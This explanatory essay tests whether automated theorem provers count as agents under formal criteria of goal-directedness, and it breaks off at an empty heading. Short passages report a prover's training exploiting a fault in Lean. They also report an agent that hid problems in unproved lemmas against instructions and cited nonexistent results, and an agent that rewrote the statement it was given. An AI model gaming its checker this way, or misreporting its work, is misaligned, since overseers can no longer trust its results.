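# Applying formal criteria of agency and goal-directedness to automated theorem provers

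## Theorem provers and the question asked about them

An automated theorem prover is a program that takes a mathematical claim, stated in a precise logical language, and looks for a proof of it. Computer scientists have written such programs since the 1950s. The early ones worked through exercises in logic, and later ones help engineers verify chips and software. In the last few years, researchers have built provers around large neural networks, and some of these have settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

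In ordinary speech, a system is goal-directed when it acts to bring about a result, and an agent is roughly a system that does so on its own account. Neither word has an agreed definition, and researchers have proposed several tests to make them more precise. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the test is whether an observer can usefully predict a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. *Optimization power* is greater when a smaller share of the possible results is at least as good as the one the system reached. Under *causal definitions*, the test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better than chance the system's choices can be predicted from a goal. A system passes a *coherence test* if its choices fit one stable ordering of the options.

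Theorem provers are an awkward case for all of these tests. A prover has something that looks much like a goal, with an exact criterion of success, yet few people would call a logic program from the 1990s an agent. The classification has some practical importance because theorists of AI risk have long argued that a capable goal-directed system would tend to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal. In an old thought experiment, usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the earth's resources to build computers for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody expects this of the provers that logicians run on their laptops. The question is which provers count as agents, by which test, and whether the answer is any guide to danger. No published work appears to run the whole set of tests on theorem provers, and applying a definition to a prover requires choices that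 the definition's proposers did not have to make.

### Formal proofs and the program that checks them

Proofs in mathematics journals skip steps and rely on the reader to fill them in. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program called a proof checker can check it. Most of the recent provers work with Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A Lean user builds a proof out of *tactics*, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

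*Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Formal Mathematics* (Poesia, 2026) gives a small example from the arithmetic of the natural numbers. Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* plus the successor of *m* is the successor of *n* + *m*. Neither rule directly gives 0 + *n* = *n*, so that claim needs a proof. The induction tactic replaces the claim with two goals. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, follows directly from the first rule. The second is to show that 0 plus the successor of *n* equals the successor of *n*, given the hypothesis that 0 + *n* = *n*. The second rule turns the left-hand side into the successor of 0 + *n*, and the hypothesis turns that into the successor of *n*, which completes the proof.

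Tactics can be elaborate programs, and they can have bugs, so Lean checks the finished proof with a small trusted part called the kernel. In the slides for his talk *Lean*, the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, shows Lean immediately rejecting an attempt to prove that 3 is odd by claiming that it equals 2 × 2 + 1. He tells users, "You only need to trust the small kernel", and Lean has several independent kernels for users who don't want to rely on just one.

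The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, once a proof compiles, a human needs to read only the top-level statement and its supporting definitions. That reading matters in practice. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind prover on a question of Paul Erdős about the "density" of a set of integers, and it found a proof for one sense of the word. Mathematicians then amended the question to specify another sense, lower density, and the prover solved that version too.

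Checking a proof usually takes little computation, but finding one requires a search. At any point in a proof many tactics apply, most of them take arguments, and each creates new goals with their own choices. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, holds over 267,000 theorems by Ju and colleagues' count, and a prover could try to cite any of them at any step. Even with only ten sensible options at each of twenty steps, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to consider. Provers can make only a limited number of attempts, and they differ mainly in how they use them. A failed search also settles little, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. *OEIS Open* (2026), an evaluation of language models on conjectures about integer sequences, notes that some conjectures might be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither the conjecture nor its negation can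 be proved from them.

### Saturation provers

E and Vampire are hand-built provers for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Given a list of axioms and a conjecture, each prover negates the conjecture, adds the negation to the axioms, and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the axioms and the negated conjecture cannot all be true, so the conjecture follows from the axioms.

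The prover first rewrites everything as *clauses*, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Suppose the axioms are that every multiple of four is even and that 12 is a multiple of four, and the conjecture is that 12 is even. The clauses are:

1. *x* is not a multiple of four, or *x* is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of four.
3. 12 is not even.

The main routine, the given-clause loop, keeps a processed set of clauses, which starts empty, and an unprocessed set. On each turn the prover picks one unprocessed clause, the *given clause*, and discards it if it adds nothing to the processed set. Otherwise it combines the given clause with the processed clauses in every way its inference rules allow, puts the conclusions into the unprocessed set, and moves the given clause into the processed set.

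In the example, the prover picks clause 1 and derives nothing, because there is nothing to combine it with yet. Clause 2 combines with clause 1 to give clause 4, "12 is even". Clause 3 combines with clause 1 to give clause 5, "12 is not a multiple of four". The prover then picks clause 4 and combines it with clause 3, which leaves no alternatives. The result is the empty clause, the contradiction that completes the proof, and the prover outputs the chain of steps that led to it. The proof doesn't use clause 5. In a hard problem, nearly all the clauses the loop derives go unused, and the unprocessed set can grow into the millions.

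The only real choice on each turn is which clause to process next. The usual rule alternates between short clauses and old ones, with weights that the developers or users set. If no clause is passed over forever and the inference rules are complete, the loop will reach a contradiction if there is one. During a run, the prover's only new input is the clauses it derives, and in the standard configuration one run does not affect the next.

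### Trained search provers

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, also searches, but a neural network that has learned from earlier proofs guides the search. The company announced the system in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go. The analogy with games is fairly close. A position is the set of goals left to prove in Lean, a move is a tactic, and a position with no goals left is a win.

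A run starts from a theorem stated in Lean, which forms the root of a tree. The network proposes tactics for the current goal and estimates how promising they are. The blog post *alphaproof and the imo* explains that these estimates guide a tree search, which lets the system look more than one move ahead. The search follows a path down the tree, favouring branches with high estimates or few visits, and tries a new tactic at the end. Lean returns an error or a new set of goals. The search then passes an estimate of the new position back up the path, which changes the branches it will favour next time. If a tactic splits a goal in two, as induction did above, both halves need a proof before the branch is finished. The run ends with a complete sequence of tactics, a proof that the statement is false, or nothing if the budget runs out.

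A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, produced training problems for the network by translating around one million informal problems into formal ones. Over several weeks, AlphaProof proved or disproved millions of statements. Lean checked the proofs without human grading, and each proof it verified reinforced the network, which could then tackle harder problems.

AlphaProof kept training while it worked on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. It generated variations of each problem and learned from its proofs of them until it could solve the original. For example, it might first try a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound, according to an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli that Rute (2024) relays in a discussion among Lean users. The network's weights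 therefore changed while it was working on a single problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems this way, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold-medal threshold, but some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Whole-proof language models

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name that has 671 billion parameters and keeps no search tree. The model receives the theorem as text and writes a complete Lean proof, one token at a time. In one mode it writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before the proof, and in another it writes the code directly. Lean checks the proof only when it is complete. The model does not receive the result, and another attempt starts again from the theorem.

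Such models make up for this with many attempts. On the test half of miniF2F, a set of 244 problems mostly from school competitions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of the theorems with 32 attempts at each and 88.9% with 8,192, a gain of 6.5 percentage points from 256 times as many attempts. On the harder PutnamBench, which draws on an undergraduate competition, it solved 49 of 658 problems.

The checker has a much larger part in training. In each round of reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues took 256 problems and had the model write 32 candidate proofs for each. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, they also penalized proofs whose structure departed from the plan in the model's reasoning. Some of the proofs from this training exploited a fault in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2 belongs to the same family, but its developers also trained it to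 correct its own proofs using Lean's error messages, which makes it somewhat closer to the provers described next.

### Tool-using prover agents

By 2026 several of the strongest provers were general language models in a loop with tools. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.5 with no additional training. The agent receives a Lean file with the theorem stated and the proof missing, and it outputs a Lean file that compiles. At each step the model selects an action, such as inspecting the pending goals, running a piece of code, trying several tactics at the same point, searching Mathlib for a relevant theorem, querying a second language model for advice, or editing the proof. Whatever Lean returns, including error messages, is added to the text the model reads before its next step.

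One of the tools is an "informal prover", in which one copy of a Gemini model writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language and another criticizes it, for up to twenty rounds. On the 2025 Putnam competition, the North American mathematics contest for undergraduates, the agent solved four of the twelve problems without this tool and eleven with it. It solved the last one, A5, after Liu and colleagues split off the central lemma for a separate subagent, and this took 34 hours. On problem B4, they also compared revising one solution in response to criticism with writing ten independent solutions, using the same number of calls for each. Revision led to a formal proof in five rounds, while the independent solutions led to none. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the tool helps because the model revises its solution in response to criticism.

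The agent can also change the task it was given, which a saturation prover cannot do. While helping mathematicians formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, the agent sometimes detected that a statement it was supposed to prove was false and rewrote the statement.

Other designs add memory and a division of labour. In OpenProver, which Kripner and Straka (2026) released as open-source software, a planning model keeps a written "whiteboard" of the current plan and failed attempts, and hands out tasks to worker models that cannot see one another's reasoning. A third set of models criticizes the workers' output. OpenProver, using the language model Kimi K2.5, proved 57.3% of 185 undergraduate-level theorems. The same model proved 36.8% in one long conversation with the same text budget and unlimited access to Lean.

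### What these provers could do by 2026

Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam, as did AxiomProver, a closed system from Axiom Math. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven and Harmonic's Aristotle ten. Liu and colleagues allowed about $50 of computing for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for A5. Competition problems have known solutions, however, so work on unsolved problems is now the better measure of ability.

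Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the largest trial of that kind. Their main agent runs many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which edits partial proofs, submits them to Lean and can call AlphaProof to fill in gaps. Other models rank the partial proofs, and the best-ranked become starting points for further attempts. The team ran the agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had a statement in a public Lean collection, and it solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine were parts of one question that had been open since 1970. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

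The success rates are about 2.5% on the Erdős problems and 9% on the OEIS conjectures, but the second figure somewhat overstates the prover's ability. According to *OEIS Open*, a language model chose the conjectures from a pool of 2,649. It was told to prefer good candidates for automated proof and to avoid famous problems. Few of the Erdős problems were filtered in a similar way.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then retried the nine solved Erdős problems with a much simpler agent that has no ranking, shared memory or AlphaProof. Each copy of the model repeatedly edits the proof in response to Lean's errors, and if a session ends without a proof, it leaves a comment with its findings for the next session. This basic agent solved all nine. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. The basic agent solved none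 of the nine with smaller language models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none in its low-compute search mode without the extra training on variants. The comparison shows that a plain loop of writing and checking, around a strong enough language model, can produce new mathematics. It doesn't show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved, because the nine were chosen from those the elaborate agent had already solved.

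In many unsuccessful attempts, the agent put the whole difficulty of the problem into a helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left the lemma unproved. It did this even when instructed not to. In others, it relied on "known results" from the literature that did not exist. Lean's check kept both kinds of failed attempt out of the list of solved problems.

Newer evaluations use open problems as the standard test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 open conjectures, written in Lean, that a prover must prove or disprove.

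### A toy problem

Real provers are too large to run the tests on by hand, so a small example with invented numbers is useful. A proof in this toy problem has exactly five steps, and each step applies one of four rules, *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*. That makes 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences, of which the checker accepts only *bdaac* and *cadba*. Unlike Lean, the checker gives no partial feedback and can only accept or reject a whole sequence.

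Three systems attempt this problem. The *searching prover* submits sequences to the checker in alphabetical order and returns the first that passes. The checker rejects the first 450, and the prover returns *bdaac* on the 451st try. The *lookup prover* has *bdaac* stored and returns it without consulting the checker. The *random guesser* picks one of the 1,024 sequences at random and has a one in 512 chance of picking a proof.

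An observer who sees only the answers can distinguish the guesser from the other two fairly quickly, but cannot distinguish the searching prover from the lookup prover. Many people would still feel that the searching prover is trying to find a proof and that the lookup prover is not trying to do anything. A test of agency based only on results must treat these two alike, but a test based on how the results are produced may distinguish them. Real provers fall somewhere between these extremes. When a trained network writes a proof on its first attempt, the output alone does not show whether the network reproduced something close to a proof in its training data or constructed a new one.

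### Where the system ends

Before applying any test, one has to decide what "the system" is. For AlphaProof, it could be a single run, with one theorem, one search tree and a network whose weights stay fixed throughout. It could be the trained network, which persists across runs and supplies a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on observations, for any theorem submitted. Or it could be the whole training process, including the translated problems, the calls to Lean and the procedure for updating the weights, which changes the policy over several weeks so that more proofs pass.

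The choice of system can change the verdict. A run of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produces text and receives no feedback, so the model has no failure to respond to within the run. Its training process generated 8,192 candidate proofs in each round and shifted the model towards those that Lean accepted, which looks much more like the searching prover. The lookup prover raises the same issue. Its table does not search, but if somebody filled it by running a search, then a system that includes that person has searched for a proof. E's developers have adjusted its settings over the years, but it has no training process in the usual sense.

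AlphaProof learns from variants of a theorem while trying to prove it. Its weights change during the attempt, so a run is hard to separate from training. With tool-using agents, one has to decide whether Lean, the library search and the second language model belong to the agent or to its environment. Numina-Lean-Agent uses a general-purpose network that people also use to write software and answer unrelated questions, so a verdict on a single run of the prover may apply to very little of what that network can do.

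## The intentional stance: predicting a prover by its goal

Under the intentional stance, treating a system as an agent means predicting its behavior from its supposed beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971) explained the idea in *Intentional Systems* using a chess-playing computer. An opponent trying to predict the computer's next move can choose among three strategies, which Dennett called stances.

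From the *physical stance*, the opponent works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would mean tracing signals through every circuit, which Dennett considered possible in principle but pointless. The physical stance is more useful for predicting the effects of breakdowns, such as that a computer that isn't plugged in will not reply. From the *design stance*, the opponent ignores the hardware, assumes that each part does its job, and follows the program's instructions. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether they contain springs or chips. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent asks which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict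 from the design stance, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human opponent.

The intentional stance rarely lets us predict the exact move. As Dennett noted in *True Believers* (1981), a typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. The stance narrows the options to those few. It works the same way with people. Many can predict which side a politician will take in a speech, though nobody can predict the exact words.

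For Dennett, a system counts as a believer only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, so not everything is an agent. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there, but this description predicts nothing the observer didn't already know. How well the stance works is an objective fact, even though the observer chooses whether to adopt it. Dennett imagined Martians who could compute the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would predict the exact sounds with which he orders 500 shares, but if they used only physics they would miss that countless other sounds would have placed the same order.

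### What "it wants a proof" predicts

To apply the stance to E, an observer assumes that E believes the axioms and the clauses it has derived so far, and that it wants a proof of the conjecture. On an easy theorem, the observer predicts that E will produce a proof, and is usually right. The goal helps much less in predicting which clause E will process next. In the example about 12 being even, the prover had to choose at one point between "12 is even" and "12 is not a multiple of four". Either would have given a contradiction on that turn, so the goal gives no reason to predict one over the other. But E's source code is open, so anyone can predict the choice exactly by following its selection rule.

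The design stance also explains most of the success on easy theorems. Someone who knows that the loop favors short clauses and never passes over a clause forever can expect it to find short proofs, without attributing desires to it. The intentional stance is still a convenient shortcut, because an exact prediction from the code takes about as much computation as running the prover. But it can mislead. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system all the relevant truths that its experience has made available. An observer who follows this rule would expect E to reuse yesterday's proof when given the same theorem again, but in its standard configuration E repeats the whole search.

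A language-model prover has no comparable design to read. An engineer can run DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but nobody can predict the next line of a proof by reading its 671 billion parameters. Prediction therefore relies more on the goal. From the goal, an observer can predict that the output will be Lean code, that the code will address the theorem in the prompt, and that the lemmas it cites will usually be relevant. The observer can also predict how Numina-Lean-Agent will respond to events. After an error message, the agent will probably change the part of the proof that failed or search for the theorem it needs.

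These predictions depend on which goal the observer chooses. Numina-Lean-Agent sometimes rewrote a statement that it had found to be false. This is surprising if its goal is to prove the statement it was given, but not if its goal is to help formalize the paper or produce a file that compiles. The prover that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on the Erdős problems often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma, which brought it no closer to a proof. Dennett's method lets the observer assume imperfect rationality, but each such allowance weakens the predictions. To predict these lemmas, it is more useful to know that the model learned to write by imitating mathematical text, where lemmas of this kind are common.

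*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of attributing agency to a system, and perhaps its indispensability, as at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. It also answers the objection that such systems merely minimize a loss function, the measure of error used in training, by arguing that some of their internal states could still come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product. By this standard, a language-model prover has a better claim to agency than E. But this is partly because people don't understand how its weights work, and an engineer who learned to read them would rely less on the goal to predict the prover. Dennett's Martians suggest a partial reply. Even if the weights were fully understood, the prover's many different attempts at a theorem would still tend towards texts that Lean accepts.

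### Comparing agents with devices

According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), the intentional stance could be developed into a formal rule for choosing descriptions by their predictive or explanatory power. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already turned a simplified version, which leaves out the design stance, into a calculation. An observer uses a record of a system's inputs and outputs to compare two kinds of description. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes.

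Each kind covers many hypotheses. The device mixture, *M<sub>d</sub>*, is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the devices under consideration give to the observed outputs. The agent mixture, *M<sub>g</sub>*, is the same average over possible goals. If the observer starts with even odds between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | record) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*)

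A device whose description takes *ℓ* bits can be given the weight 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves the weight. A complicated device then has to predict much better than a simple one to be preferred. Orseau and colleagues use this to explain why a thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary parameters, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a whole-proof language model could count as an agent even though it keeps no search tree.

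The test used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chose the triangle's path, and the program computed whether a device or an agent described it better. A device reacts only to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which makes 24 possible situations. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better fit.

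| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better fit |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

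The gap of about 6.9 for the direct path to the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient path to the blue balloon also looks like an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach for a device that only reacts to the next cell.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the hypotheses the observer includes. The agent mixture fitted the change of balloons well only because Orseau and colleagues had added hypotheses in which an agent changes its goal. Without them, the agent mixture scored 92.1, and the device mixture would have fitted better. For the random path, the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The two probabilities must add up to one, so one description can get a high probability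 even when both fit poorly.

### The toy problem as a test case

The same calculation is easy to do for the toy problem, with invented numbers. Suppose an observer sees the searching prover's answers to a series of problems, each with 1,024 possible sequences and two proofs. The goal hypothesis is that the prover returns a proof and has no preference between the two, so it gives the observed answer a probability of 1/2. A know-nothing device, which treats all sequences alike, gives the answer a probability of 1/1,024. The goal hypothesis does better by a factor of 512, or 9 bits, on every problem. With even starting odds, one problem makes the odds 512 to 1 in favour of an agent. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a relative of this test, also compares a goal with chance but does not include rival devices.)

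Another device hypothesis contains the prover's exact program. It predicts every answer with certainty, while the goal hypothesis loses one bit per problem because it doesn't specify which of the two proofs will appear. Suppose the program takes 2,000 more bits to describe than either the goal or the device with no information about the prover. For each hypothesis, the table adds any extra description length to the bits lost through imperfect prediction, and the hypothesis with the lowest total is preferred.

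| Problems seen | Goal | Know-nothing device | Exact program | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | Agent ahead by 9 bits |
| 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Agent ahead by about 1,800 bits |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 | Device ahead by 1,000 bits |

The prover is the same in every row. If the know-nothing device were the only alternative, the goal's lead would grow forever. With the exact program included, the lead peaks at about 200 problems and disappears after 2,000. The odds then reverse within 20 problems, from 1,024 to 1 for an agent ten problems before the tie to 1,024 to 1 for a device ten problems after it.

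Orseau and colleagues give the general result behind these numbers. If the class includes every computable device, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the correct device by at most the length of that device's description. They also point out that such a class contains an "interpreter", a program that takes any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, and the agent's advantage can't exceed that number, however long the record is.

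The observer can also change the result by refining the goal. "It wants the alphabetically first proof" predicts the searching prover's answers perfectly and takes far fewer than 2,000 bits to state, so the exact program would never become the better explanation. But this goal looks much like a description of the program. The verdict depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises this difficulty about attributing goals in general.

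Whether the searching prover looks like an agent or a device also depends on which outputs the observer records. From its answers alone, it looks like an agent and cannot be distinguished from the lookup prover. If the observer also records every sequence submitted to the checker, it looks like a device, because the goal hypothesis predicts those submissions poorly. Without information about where a proof is, the goal of finding one does not favor any untried sequence over another, so the goal hypothesis loses up to 10 bits on each submission. After about 200 submissions on the first problem, the 2,000-bit program is already ahead. By the 451st, when the prover finds *bdaac*, the goal hypothesis has lost about 4,340 bits.

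Real provers probably follow the same pattern. When E has a million unprocessed clauses and the goal favours none of them, the goal hypothesis needs about 20 extra bits to specify the next choice. If E's program took ten million bits to describe, an invented figure, describing the program would become the shorter option within 500,000 such choices. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the weights alone would take more than five trillion bits at eight bits per parameter. Even if knowing them saved 10,000 bits on each proof, it would take over 500 million proofs to make up for their length. A smaller language model that writes typical Lean code would be a stronger alternative to the goal hypothesis, since it would predict names, formatting and common tactics that the goal leaves open. An observer who compares the goal hypothesis only with the exact weights will call the prover an agent, but may not do so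 after including the smaller model.

A short goal can also require a great deal of computation to use. To calculate the 1/2 in the toy problem, the observer has to know which two sequences are proofs. For an unsolved problem, the observer would have to solve it first. Orseau and colleagues point out a related imbalance: if the observer penalizes devices for slow computation but does not penalize agents for the computation needed to find their best actions, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest giving goals a lower prior weight to compensate. The observer can also make a less detailed prediction, such as "Lean will accept the output", which is easy to check and does not require knowing the proof in advance.

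### Beliefs in a machine's internal state

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows how the system works and ask whether its internal states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs. They do not compare predictions. Their approach extends *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which covered systems that form beliefs but do not act on them.

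A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting under uncertainty. The world is in some hidden state, the agent receives partial information about it, and each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state. To interpret a machine as solving a POMDP, the observer assigns to each of the machine's internal states a probability distribution over the hidden states. When the machine receives an input and moves to a new internal state, the new distribution must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also be the best action for its current distribution, counting both immediate and future rewards. On this definition, an agent is the machine together with the POMDP used to interpret it.

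In an example from Biehl and Virgo, a machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is the first of two possibilities. The machine outputs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. This is the best policy for a decision problem that Edward Sondik had already solved.

The searching prover passes the test. Its internal state is a count of how many sequences the checker has rejected, and the hidden state is which two sequences are proofs. At the start, the observer attributes to it the belief that every pair is equally likely, so each sequence has a 1 in 512 chance of being a proof. Each rejection rules out the pairs that contain the rejected sequence, as Bayes' rule requires. After 450 rejections, each of the remaining 574 sequences has a 1 in 287 chance. If the reward is for finding a proof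 soon, every untried sequence is an equally good next choice, so alphabetical order is optimal.

The lookup prover also passes, with the single unchanging belief that *bdaac* is a proof, and it would pass even if that belief were false. Biehl and Virgo's definition requires the beliefs to be consistent, but the hidden states need not correspond to anything in the real environment, and the machine never observes the reward. The two toy provers have different interpretations, because only the searching prover's beliefs change with what the checker returns, but this is not a difference in agency under the definition.

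### Whether behaviour can rule out a goal

Both methods belong to research on "as-if" agency, which aims to describe mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, while leaving open whether real agency requires more. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work only with a system's external behaviour. They pair it with an imagined environment that includes a success signal, which the system may not be able to observe. The system is optimal for that environment if no other behaviour is more likely to succeed at least once.

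This definition of success suits provers, because one accepted proof is enough. It also implies that a system that cannot observe whether it has succeeded should act as if it has not, since its later actions matter only in that case. Suppose that exactly one of two candidate proofs is correct, and that the first has a 60% chance of being correct. A prover with two attempts and no access to the verdicts should submit the first candidate and then the second, which guarantees success. Submitting the first candidate twice would succeed only 60% of the time.

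DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has no record of its earlier attempts, so it cannot alternate deliberately. If the prover in the example had the same limitation, its best policy would be to choose at random, taking the first candidate 60% of the time. This policy succeeds in 76% of cases. Random choices can therefore be optimal for a system without memory, even if they look purposeless. McGregor and colleagues discuss a classic puzzle in which a driver without memory does best by choosing at random.

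Their main result is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by their behaviour. They prove that for any deterministic system, one that always responds to the same history in the same way, there is some environment and goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. To show this, they construct an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. With fixed settings, E is deterministic, so there is a goal for which its every choice of clause is uniquely right, namely to choose exactly those clauses. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the researchers say that their work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

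The theorem defeats any test that requires only that some goal fit, but it does less damage to a comparison that penalizes complicated goals. A goal that specifies every clause E will choose is about as long as E's program, whereas "return a proof" is short and applies to every theorem. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank interpretations in this way, and that Dennett's idea requires some to be more useful than others. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute. Until someone works this out, the verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer considers and which language the observer uses to measure their length.

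### What a prover would have beliefs about

Any theory of belief based on ideal rationality is hard to apply to a prover. Dennett argued in 1971 that attributing beliefs to a system is useless unless one also supposes that it believes what follows from them. Otherwise the observer could never rule out that it will do something stupid. Taken strictly, this means that the prover E believes every theorem as soon as it receives the axioms and has nothing left to find. Dennett later said that observers should begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards, but people run a prover only because it has not yet derived what follows from its axioms.

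Probability theory has the same problem. If the axioms are certain, all their consequences have probability 1 from the start, and deriving one provides no new information. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar contains seven biscuits but not that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both statements describe the same state of the world, so McGregor and colleagues' framework cannot distinguish the two beliefs. Almost all of a prover's work is moving between statements that are equivalent in this way.

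The searching prover suggests a way around this, which is to treat the checker's future verdicts as unknown facts about the world and the beliefs as being about which attempts will succeed. In E, the belief state would be the two sets of clauses, together with the weights that favour some clauses over others. The weights are a crude estimate of which clauses will lead to a contradiction, and results do not change them in a standard run. AlphaProof is a better candidate, because Lean's responses change its estimates of the positions in its search tree. But Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact updating by Bayes' rule and fully optimal actions, a standard that the simple searching prover meets. AlphaProof revises its estimates with a practical rule instead, so it does not meet the standard under the natural interpretation.

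For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the belief state during a run would have to be in the text it has written and the network's internal activity, neither of which contains any verdict from Lean. Numina-Lean-Agent's text does include Lean's replies, so an observer can attribute to it the belief that a particular tactic has failed. OpenProver's planning model keeps a whiteboard, which is even closer to a readable belief state. An observer can test the attribution, because a note that lists an approach as hopeless was not working as a belief if the planner assigns that approach again without a new reason.

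A further question is what makes any of these beliefs about mathematics. Dennett pointed out that a simple thermostat's control mechanism could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that its states are about heat. He thought that a system with richer connections to the world would work in fewer other settings. The searching prover is like the thermostat, because the same program would search for the combination if it were connected to a lock with five dials and four letters on each. Numina-Lean-Agent would be much harder to transfer, because it relies on Lean's error messages and on searching a library of theorems. If someone did connect it to a lock, the underlying language model might detect the change and try another approach, as Dennett expected of a system whose internal states represent its surroundings.

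## Optimization power: how small a target a prover hits

A goal helps an observer to predict a system only if it rules out most of what could happen. "It will return a proof" rules out nearly every sequence of steps, whereas "it will return some text" rules out almost nothing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. The observer needs an ordering of the outcomes from least to most preferred, and a way to count them. The score is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached, converted to bits:

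OP(*x*) = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good as *x* / all outcomes)

If there are eight outcomes and no ties, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so a result that only one outcome in a million matches or beats scores about 20 bits. Scores on independent tasks add because these shares multiply.

Yudkowsky connected the measure to the intentional stance by requiring that a goal shorten the description of what the system does, much as Orseau and colleagues later did. Attributing a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads doesn't meet this requirement, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, an observer could still claim that a mind wanted exactly that string, and the score would be 30 bits. *Defining optimization* lists this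 as a difficult case for any definition. The observer can avoid the problem by fixing the preference ordering before seeing the result, which is easier for provers than for most systems because the theorem and the checker define success in advance.

### Scores in the toy problem

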